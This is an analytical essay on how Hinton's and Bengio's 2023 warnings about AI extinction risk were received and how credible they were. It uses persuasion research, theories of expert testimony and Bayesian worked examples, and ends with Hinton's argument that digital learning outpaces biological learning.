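# The 2023 AI Risk Warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Their Effect on Credibility

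## The three award winners and the claim about their influence

In the spring of 2023, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned publicly that artificial intelligence might one day endanger humanity's survival. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for the work on deep learning that underlies modern AI. LeCun rejected the warning. Commentators often credit Hinton and Bengio with making extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans, a subject that journalists and policymakers could take seriously, which the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had not managed to do in 2014 and 2015. They may deserve the credit, but a great deal else happened in AI during the same few months, so it is easy to overstate their influence.

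### The award and the "godfather" label

In conventional programming, a person writes out the steps a computer follows. In deep learning, the programmer supplies examples, such as photographs paired with the word "cat", and a learning algorithm finds the patterns that connect them. The algorithm stores those patterns in an artificial neural network by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple computing elements, which are arranged in many layers (hence "deep").

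The Association for Computing Machinery announced the three winners of its annual Turing Award on 27 March 2019, crediting each man with separate advances (ACM, 2019). In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a neural network could learn its own internal representations of data through backpropagation, which traces an error at the output back through the layers and corrects each connection. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent image-recognition contest. Bengio published a paper in 2000 that represented the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and his group later introduced a form of "attention", a technique for giving more weight to the relevant parts of an input. Today's chatbots depend on both ideas. LeCun developed convolutional networks, a design suited to images, and in the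 late 1980s was the first to train one on handwritten digits.

The three were close colleagues. LeCun did postdoctoral work under Hinton, and he and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. By 2019, Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta) and a professor at New York University, and Bengio had stayed in Montreal as a professor and head of the research institute Mila. In the early 2000s, they belonged to a small group that still believed in neural networks. Hinton took the prize as a sign of acceptance "that this stuff isn't crazy", according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. All three therefore came to 2023 with a record of having been right when most of their colleagues were doubtful, which supports LeCun's credibility as much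 as that of the two who warned.

Journalists often compare the Turing Award, which carries a $1 million prize, to a Nobel Prize. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, more than a year after his warning. It may affect how people receive his views now, but it cannot explain the response to his warning in 2023.

The three winners were probably called "godfathers" before the award, although Fortune wrote in May 2023 that they had earned the nickname "godfathers of AI" with it in 2019. At the time of the award, BloombergQuint's *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award* reported that people "often" called the three by that name, while the University of Toronto applied "godfather" to Hinton alone. The Verge, in a report that MacSurfer copied, used the broader "godfathers of AI", and ACM's headline used "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". The award probably spread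 the existing nickname, which widened from one branch of AI to the whole field. "Godfather of AI" suggests authority over every question about AI, including its social consequences, whereas the award recognised engineering and concepts in neural networks.

### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within two months it had 100 million monthly users, Global News reported (Mannie, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023.

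On 25 March CBS (2023) aired an interview with Hinton, who was still at Google. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed, put the chance somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and then said that such an outcome was "not inconceivable". The question came moments after he had talked about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, and he declined to go further. This was a weak warning, but news articles often repeated the phrase without this context.

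The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the same week. The institute dates the letter 22 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The risks they listed included propaganda, job losses and "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Bengio co-signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and told a press conference that six months would not be enough but that "we have to start somewhere".

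Hinton did not sign. He told CNN that the United States should not stop while countries such as China carried on, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* records. (The magazine's writer also put LeCun among the signatories, which is a mistake.)

On 1 May, the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He had given notice in April. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) summarises the interview, in which he said that researchers should slow down until they knew how to control the technology. He also warned of nearer dangers, including a flood of false text and images. After some readers took his resignation as a protest against Google, Hinton explained on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very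 responsibly".

Three weeks later, on 22 May, Bengio (2023) presented his concern in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity, and perhaps the species. He wrote that no such system yet existed and that AI scientists disagreed deeply about the danger. His essay went well beyond the pause letter by directly addressing how a loss of control could happen.

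The plainest of the warnings appeared on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence, the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that task "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people had signed, reported Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) sorts the best-known of them into groups:

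- the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, with other executives from Microsoft and Google;
- authors of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning;
- professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology;
- three Turing Award winners, namely Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman.

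Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. No leader from Meta signed. LeCun, who worked there, dismissed talk of AI doom as "preposterously ridiculous", according to an MIT Technology Review article by Will Douglas Heaven, reproduced by Low (2023).

### The permission claim

The claim that insiders had changed the standing of AI risk is as old as the warnings. On 2 May 2023, the Associated Press article *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* named Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger among those sounding alarms, and added that the concerns of AI researchers were "attracting particular attention". *Neuron Makers*, an undated online book, states more bluntly that people worried about existential risk had been "easy to wave away" until the pause letter put a Turing Award winner on the same document as a co-inventor of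 the personal computer, which made the worry "respectable to voice in public".

The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's May *Statement on AI Risk* had something similar in mind. They explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A belief is common knowledge when each person holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who thinks he is alone in worrying will keep quiet, but he has less to fear once he has seen the list of names. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders, a phrase that Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* repeated.

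The permission claim, in its general form, is that the two laureates' warnings made it safe for journalists and officials to treat extinction risk as a serious subject. It concerns reputations, and it could be true even if the danger is imaginary. A reporter who thinks extinction very unlikely may still conclude, after Hinton, that writing about it will not look foolish. The claim bundles together four assertions that need different evidence:

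1. The warnings were informative. Hinton and Bengio were more likely to raise the alarm if the danger was real than if it was not, so a listener who heard them had some reason to change an opinion.
2. Journalists treated the warnings differently from earlier ones, with more space, more prominence or less ridicule than Hawking and Musk had received.
3. Officials acted or spoke because of the warnings, and did not merely quote them in support of decisions they would have taken anyway.
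4. Audiences responded to who was speaking. The same words from a less distinguished person would have moved them less.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Editors might put a laureate on the front page without making readers more worried. A minister might quote Hinton because quoting a famous name is easy. The two men's standing may also have gained an audience for a forecast that their expertise does not support, in which case the warnings were influential but not very informative.

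### Several causes at once

The dates cannot settle the question, because only 77 days separate the release of GPT-4 from the Statement on AI Risk, and most of the possible causes fall between them. Besides the events already described, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about AI risk for many years, published an essay in Time on 29 March calling for AI development to be shut down. Some of the same people were also behind more than one of the main warnings.

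| Event in 2023 | Hinton | Bengio | Heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | no | yes | no |
| Hinton's departure from Google, 1 May | yes | no | no |
| Essay on rogue AIs, 22 May | no | yes | no |
| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May | yes | yes | yes |

The statement is the hardest of these to interpret. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign the pause letter, as Cheddar noted, so their support for a warning about extinction was news in itself. Roose's article credited "industry leaders" in both its headline and its opening sentence. Hinton's departure is the easiest to interpret because he was the only one speaking, but his scientific standing, his nickname and the drama of a resignation all reached readers in a single story, after weeks of argument over the pause letter.

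Another problem is that the new chatbots alarmed the two laureates and would also have sent reporters and ministers looking for AI experts, whatever those experts thought. Bengio describes the effect on himself in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, where he cites an "unexpected acceleration" and says he probably would not have signed a year earlier. Serious coverage would have risen after May 2023 whether the laureates had persuaded the editors or both groups had responded separately to ChatGPT.

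Other explanations for the rise in concern about AI risk fit the same dates. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's staff wrote that their own letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". They are not neutral judges of the letter, but the timing fits their claim as well as it fits the one for Hinton. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Heaven that the "chorus of voices" had become too loud to ignore, which gives more weight to how many people spoke than to who they were. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who criticised the May statement, wrote in their reply that extinction risk had gone "mainstream" that year, with mentions by 10 Downing Street and in a White House document. If they are right, the statement came too late to have started the change, though Hinton's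 resignation may have come early enough.

Later events show how much timing can affect a warning's reception. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared a post by Jacob Coxon, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with a "nearly identical" one that Jan Leike wrote on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. The magazine's writer attributed the difference to reach and the political climate, and doubted that the argument had changed. Since two such similar messages can differ more than sixteenfold in views, a contrast between how warnings were received in 2014 and 2023 cannot by itself show that the laureates' names caused the difference. Better evidence would come from officials who gave those names as a reason for acting, or from experiments that change only the speaker.

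## Why a warning from an insider might carry more weight

A warning from a famous scientist can serve as evidence. The listener reasons that such a person would probably not raise the alarm without good cause, and comes to think the danger more likely. The warning can also serve as social cover, which lets a reporter write about extinction with less fear of ridicule even if he is no more worried than before. The permission claim is mainly about cover. Most of the theory about testimony concerns a separate question, whether the warnings were also good evidence.

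### Evidence and social cover

Social psychologists have long made a similar distinction. Wendy Wood (2000), in *Attitude change*, a review of research on persuasion, takes it from a 1955 paper by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. Under informational influence, people accept what others tell them as evidence about reality, while under normative influence they conform to what others expect of them. Social cover is related to normative influence. It eases the pressure on the reporter not to write about extinction, though nobody pressures the reporter to write about it.

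Researchers may need cover to discuss AI risk as much as reporters do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed "there only are a handful of doomers", when "many people privately would express concerns about these things". PBS quotes him as saying that many had been "silently speaking among each other". His account fits the way the center gathered signatures for the Statement on AI Risk. Its staff first showed the text to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and it later reached the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Neither point is strong evidence, because Hendrycks organised the statement and had an interest in presenting its signatories as the visible part of a larger group, and anyone who collects signatures is likely to start with the best-known names.

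An eminent researcher's warning could, by itself, give colleagues enough cover to voice worries they already had. Suppose ten researchers think that AI might cause human extinction, but each will say so only after an eminent colleague has. Within a week of a laureate's warning, the number of worried researchers an outsider can count rises from zero to ten, though none of the ten has changed their mind. The outsider has still learned something, because the ten have made public what they already believed. If they had spoken up only because worry was now fashionable, the outsider would see the same ten names and learn nothing about AI.

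Disagreement among experts weakens a warning's value as evidence more than its value as cover. A listener who took Hinton's warning as evidence should lose some of the concern it added on hearing that LeCun rejects it. A reporter who wanted cover loses little, since one laureate is enough to make the subject respectable and a quarrel between laureates is a good story. If people treat the warning as evidence, surveys should also show a change in how dangerous they think AI is, whereas cover could produce many more articles and speeches without that change.

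### Testimony against interest

A warning counts as evidence only if the listener has some reason to think the speaker would not have given it if there were no danger. A credibility signal is a fact about the speaker that gives the listener such a reason before they have assessed any arguments. Two such signals are expertise and testimony against interest. Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's own standing, income or life's work, which makes it harder to explain as self-serving.

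A speaker can be an expert without being neutral, and vice versa. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) varied the two separately by asking people to value hypothetical used cars. Participants saw estimates from sources who differed in mechanical skill and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. If a skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend admits that the car is worth little, the buyer has good reason to believe him, because he knows cars and presumably wants a high price.

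*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how listeners reason about such speakers. Participants read about a small town whose main industry had to change how it disposed of waste. Rapid changes might ruin the company, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had ties to industry, others that he had ties to environmental groups. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

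This design separated two reasons for distrust. A listener who suspects knowledge bias thinks the speaker's background has distorted his view of the facts. A listener who suspects reporting bias thinks the speaker is unwilling to give an accurate account, perhaps because the audience would dislike it. When the candidate with environmental ties gave the speech, participants considered him sincere but thought his view of the problem was skewed. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants doubted his sincerity as well. He was more persuasive when he defied expectations. The researchers proposed that listeners look for the cause of a statement, and if neither the speaker's background nor his audience can account for it, they conclude that the facts probably support it.

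Listeners may suspect AI researchers of two biases. Someone who has spent his career on neural networks may be inclined to think well of them (knowledge bias), and a Google employee may keep his worries to himself (reporting bias). Hinton's warning went against both expectations, although how much weight it adds depends partly on what he gave up by leaving Google. Bengio was a professor with no such job to resign from, but he too was casting doubt on his life's work. By contrast, listeners may think a campaigner who has warned about AI for twenty years is completely honest and still learn little from hearing him warn again.

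Being predictable may hurt a speaker only modestly, however. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which speakers who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers about whom listeners had no expectations. She also predicted that surprise would stop helping once a message was too far from what the listener already believed, because the listener would then look for an explanation other than the facts. A warning of human extinction is about as extreme as a message can be, so a sceptic might attribute Hinton's warning to gloom rather than to the facts.

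Warnings from the heads of AI companies are harder to assess than those from the two laureates. A warning from Sam Altman could go against his own interest by inviting regulation that would hurt OpenAI, but it could also advertise the power of the company's products or encourage rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Popular Science quoted a critic who called the May statement "self-serving hype". The charge is weaker against Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, and Bengio, who worked at a university, though both could expect attention and moral credit for speaking out.

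### Advice that goes against an adviser's leaning

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) used a mathematical model of a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice to show why a known bias can make advice more useful. Calvert found that, under reasonable conditions, such a person should practise "selective exposure", favouring sources that tend to agree with what he already thinks, even when their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's.

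*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours military action recommends against it, the leader learns that the plan looks bad even to someone who wanted to like it, which a neutral adviser's doubts could not have shown. Myers argues that such advice stands out particularly to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes. A minister in 2023 was in a similar position, because ignoring the people who invented the technology would be hard to defend if AI later caused a disaster. Their warning was informative because it was surprising, and the surprise also gave officials a good excuse for acting on it.

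Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested the idea on newspapers that endorsed American presidential candidates. In the working-paper version, Knight and Chiang (2008) assume that a newspaper's editors have better information than their readers about the relative quality of the two candidates. The editors endorse the Democrat if this information, on a standardised scale, is above some threshold *p*. A left-leaning newspaper has a low threshold and a right-leaning one a high threshold. Readers know the threshold, but they see only the endorsement and not the information behind it. After an endorsement of the Democrat, rational readers should raise their estimate of that candidate in proportion to

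φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

where φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at *p* and 1 − Φ(p) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the right of *p*. The value is about 0.29 for a left-leaning newspaper with *p* = −1, 0.80 for a neutral one with *p* = 0, and 1.53 for a right-leaning one with *p* = 1. A Democratic endorsement should therefore move readers about five times as far if it comes from the right-leaning newspaper.

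Knight and Chiang tested this prediction using daily surveys of 32,014 people from the 2000 and 2004 campaigns. They compared readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. The Brown Daily Herald (2008) reported that surprising endorsements changed the preferences of up to 3 percent of voters, while unsurprising ones changed those of less than 1 percent. Extremely biased newspapers had little or no influence.

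The direction of the effect supports the theory, but its size is a reason for caution. A presidential election is a hard test, since many voters have already made up their minds. But newspaper readers had an advantage over people who read about Hinton, because they could know from long experience which way their paper leaned. Few members of the public could have known in May 2023 what position to expect from Hinton. Reporters had to explain both what people would expect him to say and that he had said something else, which they could do in a few words by writing that the "godfather of AI" had left Google to warn about it.

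### How a layperson can choose between experts

Surprise helps a listener judge one speaker, but the three laureates disagree with each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice can choose between two experts without becoming an expert himself. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- the number of other experts who agree with each;
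- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials;
- the interests and biases of each;
- their past track records.

Credentials do little to separate the laureates, who share the same award. Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence, do not separate them either. He gives the example of a solar eclipse. Ordinary people cannot work out in advance that an eclipse will occur on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomers were correct. The laureates' judgment of what neural networks can do has been tested in a similar way. All three believed in neural networks when most researchers did not, and people with no training can now see that the networks work. But the laureates had no similar record of predicting how technology affects society, and no one could build a record of correctly predicting human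 extinction.

The arguments are difficult for a novice to use directly, because many of their premises are technical. Goldman suggests an indirect method. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. But quick and confident answers may only mean that the expert is practised at debate.

The laureates differed in their interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. He does not suggest that the company-funded researchers were lying, and sincere experts can also be biased. In May 2023 LeCun led AI research at Meta, which would suffer if governments restricted AI, while Hinton had left Google. Judging by interests alone, a novice has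 some reason to give Hinton's opinion more weight, although LeCun might have held the same opinion wherever he worked.

Many papers have responded to *Experts*, and some are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop trying to choose between experts by judging their reliability, because this will not reliably leave the novice with a better-justified view. If that is right, the warnings may have changed many people's minds, but few of those people had good grounds for the change.

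### A worked example

How much a warning should change someone's belief in a hypothesis depends on the warning's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A warning with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence. To update a belief, a listener expresses it as odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that extinction risk from AI deserves priority from governments. The risk could deserve priority even if extinction is unlikely. All the numbers here are illustrative.

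| What the listener hears | Probability if the risk deserves priority | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Change in the listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habitual outside warner | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10% to 14% |
| An insider who reverses his view | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 10% to 40% |
| A second insider, independent of the first | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% to 80% |
| A second insider, partly dependent on the first | | | 2 | 40% to 57% |
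| A second insider who only follows the first | | | 1 | stays at 40% |
| An eminent dissenter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 57% to 43% |
| The same dissenter, with a discount for his employer's interest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 57% to 54% |

The insider's warning is much stronger evidence than the habitual warner's because he hardly ever raises the alarm when the risk is not serious, even though he is also less likely to raise it when the risk is serious. He is six times as likely to warn if the risk is serious as if it is not, so his warning raises a 10 percent probability of serious risk to 40 percent.

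The three rows for a second insider are alternatives, and so are the two for the dissenter, which both start from 57 percent. Without a discount, the dissent brings the listener's estimate back down to about 43 percent. A listener who thinks the dissenter's employer would have encouraged him to dismiss the danger in any case should raise the probability that he would dissent if the danger were real from 0.5 to 0.8. The dissent then loses most of its value as evidence.

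The result is most sensitive to the 0.05 chance that an insider reverses his view even though the risk does not deserve priority. Eminent scientists might become alarmed for reasons that have little to do with the danger, such as the shock of seeing an old idea suddenly succeed. If the chance were 0.15, the ratio would fall to 2 and the insider's warning would raise the listener's estimate to only 18 percent.

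### Expertise in building AI and in forecasting its effects

One reason to think 0.05 is too low is that neither laureate is an expert on everything the warning covers. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. Its leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but medical researchers' studies found no such effects.

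Trespass is easiest to overlook when a question belongs to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which calls for palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could cause human extinction is at least as mixed a question. The answer depends partly on how learning algorithms behave, and partly on how companies compete, how governments respond and how armies use the technology. Ballantyne cites psychological research that gives little support to the hope that an expert's general intelligence will carry over from one part to another. In one study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street failed at similar problems with pencil and paper. Ballantyne also observes that journalists coax opinions out of celebrity academics on subjects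 outside their fields. The CBS interviewer who asked Hinton about the end of humanity did much the same.

Hinton and Bengio have a partial defence, because some of the most important questions fall within their field. They are well placed to judge how quickly AI systems are improving and whether researchers understand what a large neural network has learned. Ballantyne also allows experts to claim that one thing will follow if specialists in another field establish another. Bengio comes close to this in his essay on rogue AIs, which sets out its hypotheses explicitly. Hinton's remark to CBS that extinction was "not inconceivable" was cautious too. The demand that the world treat extinction risk as a priority alongside nuclear war goes further, because it requires comparing that risk with dangers that neither man has studied professionally.

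Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually either acquire expertise in the other fields or keep their confident opinions to questions their own field can answer. He also suggests working with people from the other fields, by which he means colleagues who test each other's answers. Specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed the one-sentence May statement, but signing it did not require them to test each other's answers.

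It is also unclear whose field the laureates entered. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a response to Ballantyne, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. In 2023 no established profession had a proven ability to forecast whether AI would destroy humanity, so Hinton and Bengio had no body of qualified experts to overrule. That is also a reason to give less weight to everyone's forecasts, including LeCun's reassurances, which moves the listener in the example closer to the original 10 percent, whichever laureate he believes.

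### Friends who may share the same mistakes

Hinton and Bengio are friends and long-standing collaborators, so Bengio's warning may add less than it seems to. Goldman works out how much less. Let *H* be the hypothesis, *X* the fact that one expert believes it and *Y* the fact that a second expert believes it too. The combined likelihood ratio is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

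The first factor is the ratio for one expert alone, and the second is what the other expert contributes. If the second expert blindly follows the first, he is certain to agree whether *H* is true or false, so the second factor is 1 divided by 1 and the listener gains nothing. Goldman shows that a follower who agrees only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong. To add anything, the second expert must have some ability to notice the first one's mistakes.

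An expert who agrees with a friend could still have independent grounds if he reached his view by a separate route, such as his own experiment, or if he looked for flaws in his friend's reasons and found none. Goldman adds that the views of two experts in one field may not be independent even if neither influenced the other, because both have absorbed a third person's views. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio had also seen the same new chatbots. If ChatGPT made AI look closer to human intelligence than it was, it could have misled both of them in the same way.

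Some facts suggest that Hinton and Bengio were partly independent. Bengio signed the pause letter and Hinton did not, so neither was simply copying the other. LeCun has known both men for decades and disagrees with them, so friendship within the group does not guarantee agreement. This is not enough by Goldman's standard, because a friend can disagree often and be no better at detecting errors. Bengio's essay is more useful evidence because he set out his reasoning step by step, which gave him a chance to notice if it failed. The example uses a ratio of 2 to give him some credit for that, but the true value could lie anywhere between 1 and 6.

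In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady disputes Goldman's principle. He argues that a non-independent expert can add something, and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of leader can be informative if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. Goldman's formula can accommodate that case, because such a follower is more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right.

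*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) uses an economic model to show that overlapping advice can even be a disadvantage. In the model, a leader can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a more closely aligned adviser whose information may be redundant, or both. The leader sometimes does better to exclude the aligned adviser, because the informed one will then be more truthful. This implies that a second laureate was not necessarily the best second adviser for a government trying to understand AI risk in 2023, although two famous names would give a government more political cover than one, whether or not Bengio had reached his view independently.

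### Warnings that reach the public

Experts who are alarmed are more likely to speak out and be reported than those who see no cause for alarm. This selection greatly weakens the evidence from a single warning when many experts could have given one. Suppose that 20 researchers are eminent enough to make headlines with a warning, and that each independently has the insider's probabilities from the example. The chance that at least one of them will sound the alarm is then 99.9 percent if the risk deserves priority and 64 percent if it does not. A listener who learns only that some leading AI scientist has issued a warning should therefore apply a ratio of about 1.6. This raises the estimate from 10 percent to 15 percent, only slightly more than a warning from a habitual campaigner would.

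Some warnings also get far more public attention than others. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril", and his post received roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Fortune. Jacob Coxon's post that September drew about a hundred times as many within days. Someone who followed only the most popular posts would have a poor idea of how many insiders had resigned with a warning, and a worse one of how many had left without complaint.

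The selection problem is much smaller for a group whose membership was settled in advance. The three laureates were grouped by their award, announced four years before the warnings, and not by any worry about extinction. Warnings from two of the three are therefore more informative than a warning from one scientist among many, provided that the listener also counts LeCun, as the example does. A reader who knew only that the "godfather of AI" had left Google would have had no reason to count anyone else.

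## What Hinton and Bengio said before and after they changed their minds

An insider's reversal is strong evidence only if he held the earlier view and changed his mind because of the danger itself. Hinton and Bengio both left enough dated statements to check this. In 2023 they mainly changed their views about how soon AI might surpass people. Hinton had doubted since at least 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine, and Bengio had understood a similar argument in 2019 but had not acted on it.

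### Hinton in 2015

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Afterwards he spoke with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines. The reporter Raffi Khatchadourian was there and described the conversation in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton did not expect AI to match human intelligence for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, adding that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

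Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because she is biologically wired to respond, but that less intelligent things do not otherwise have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton was therefore no optimist before 2023. In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview, Lazarus (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". His 2015 remarks suggest that he could ignore it because he thought a machine that nobody could control was 55 years away, and so not a pressing problem. His earlier objections were to particular uses of AI, above all in war. He left Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, according to Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter to whom he announced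 his resignation from Google.

This makes his reversal somewhat less surprising, and so weaker evidence, than if he had always thought AI harmless. But it also means he had recognized the problem of control before ChatGPT alarmed him.

### The argument from digital learning

Hinton told Lazarus that for "49 of the 50 years" he had worked on neural networks, he believed that brains were better than the computer programs that imitated them. He changed his mind while looking for a way to make the programs cheaper to run. Near the end of his time at Google, he was studying whether large language models could work on analog hardware, which uses much less energy than digital chips. Part of the resulting argument is in a 2022 paper of his, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes, so he had begun to develop it before he resigned. He presented a fuller version in Cambridge on 25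 May 2023. His abstract, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and his later interviews give the steps:

1. A digital computer separates software from hardware. What a neural network has learned lies in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and engineers can run the same weights on many machines. The price is high energy use and precise manufacturing.
2. Analog hardware can save energy by exploiting the physical quirks of each device. The weights it learns are then useless on any other device, and the knowledge dies with the hardware. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. Brains work this way, because no two people's neurons have the same properties or the same connections.
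3. A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by getting another one to imitate its outputs, as a teacher does with a pupil. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people exchange about 10 bits a second.
4. Identical copies of a digital network can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that each copy gains from what all the others have learned. If the network has a trillion weights, each exchange can carry trillions of bits.
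5. Digital networks can also use backpropagation, which works better at large scale than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

Hinton concluded that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation and that it might soon be much more intelligent than people. He put it more simply to the BBC, saying it was as if 10,000 people could each learn something different and all automatically know what the others had learned (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

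The fourth step is the most important one in the argument, and it describes the technology correctly. Engineers already trained large networks by spreading the work across many machines, as specialists had known for years. Hinton's contribution was to ask what this implied about brains.

His figures are rough. In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that digital systems were "billions of times better than us" at sharing information, but in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* he put the figure in the millions. The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much anyone learns. A trillion small changes to a network's weights may encode one modest lesson, and a short sentence can teach a great deal to someone who already knows the subject. Hinton's comparison also leaves out some advantages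 that brains have. Bengio points out in his essay on rogue AIs that evolution has given brains "inductive biases", built-in tricks for learning, that current AI systems lack.

Hinton has another reason for thinking that digital systems learn well. A large language model has around a trillion connections, by his estimate, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it stores thousands of times more facts than any person knows. He argues that fitting so many facts into so few connections requires finding what different things have in common. He once asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both are chain reactions on very different scales of time and energy. The answer is some evidence for his argument, but the comparison might have been in GPT-4's training text.

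He was also impressed when Google's language model PaLM explained why a joke was funny, a test he had long had in mind. He took this as a sign that the model really understood. He told Bartlett that PaLM's explanation, the argument about sharing and the release of ChatGPT changed his mind over "a eureka month or two".

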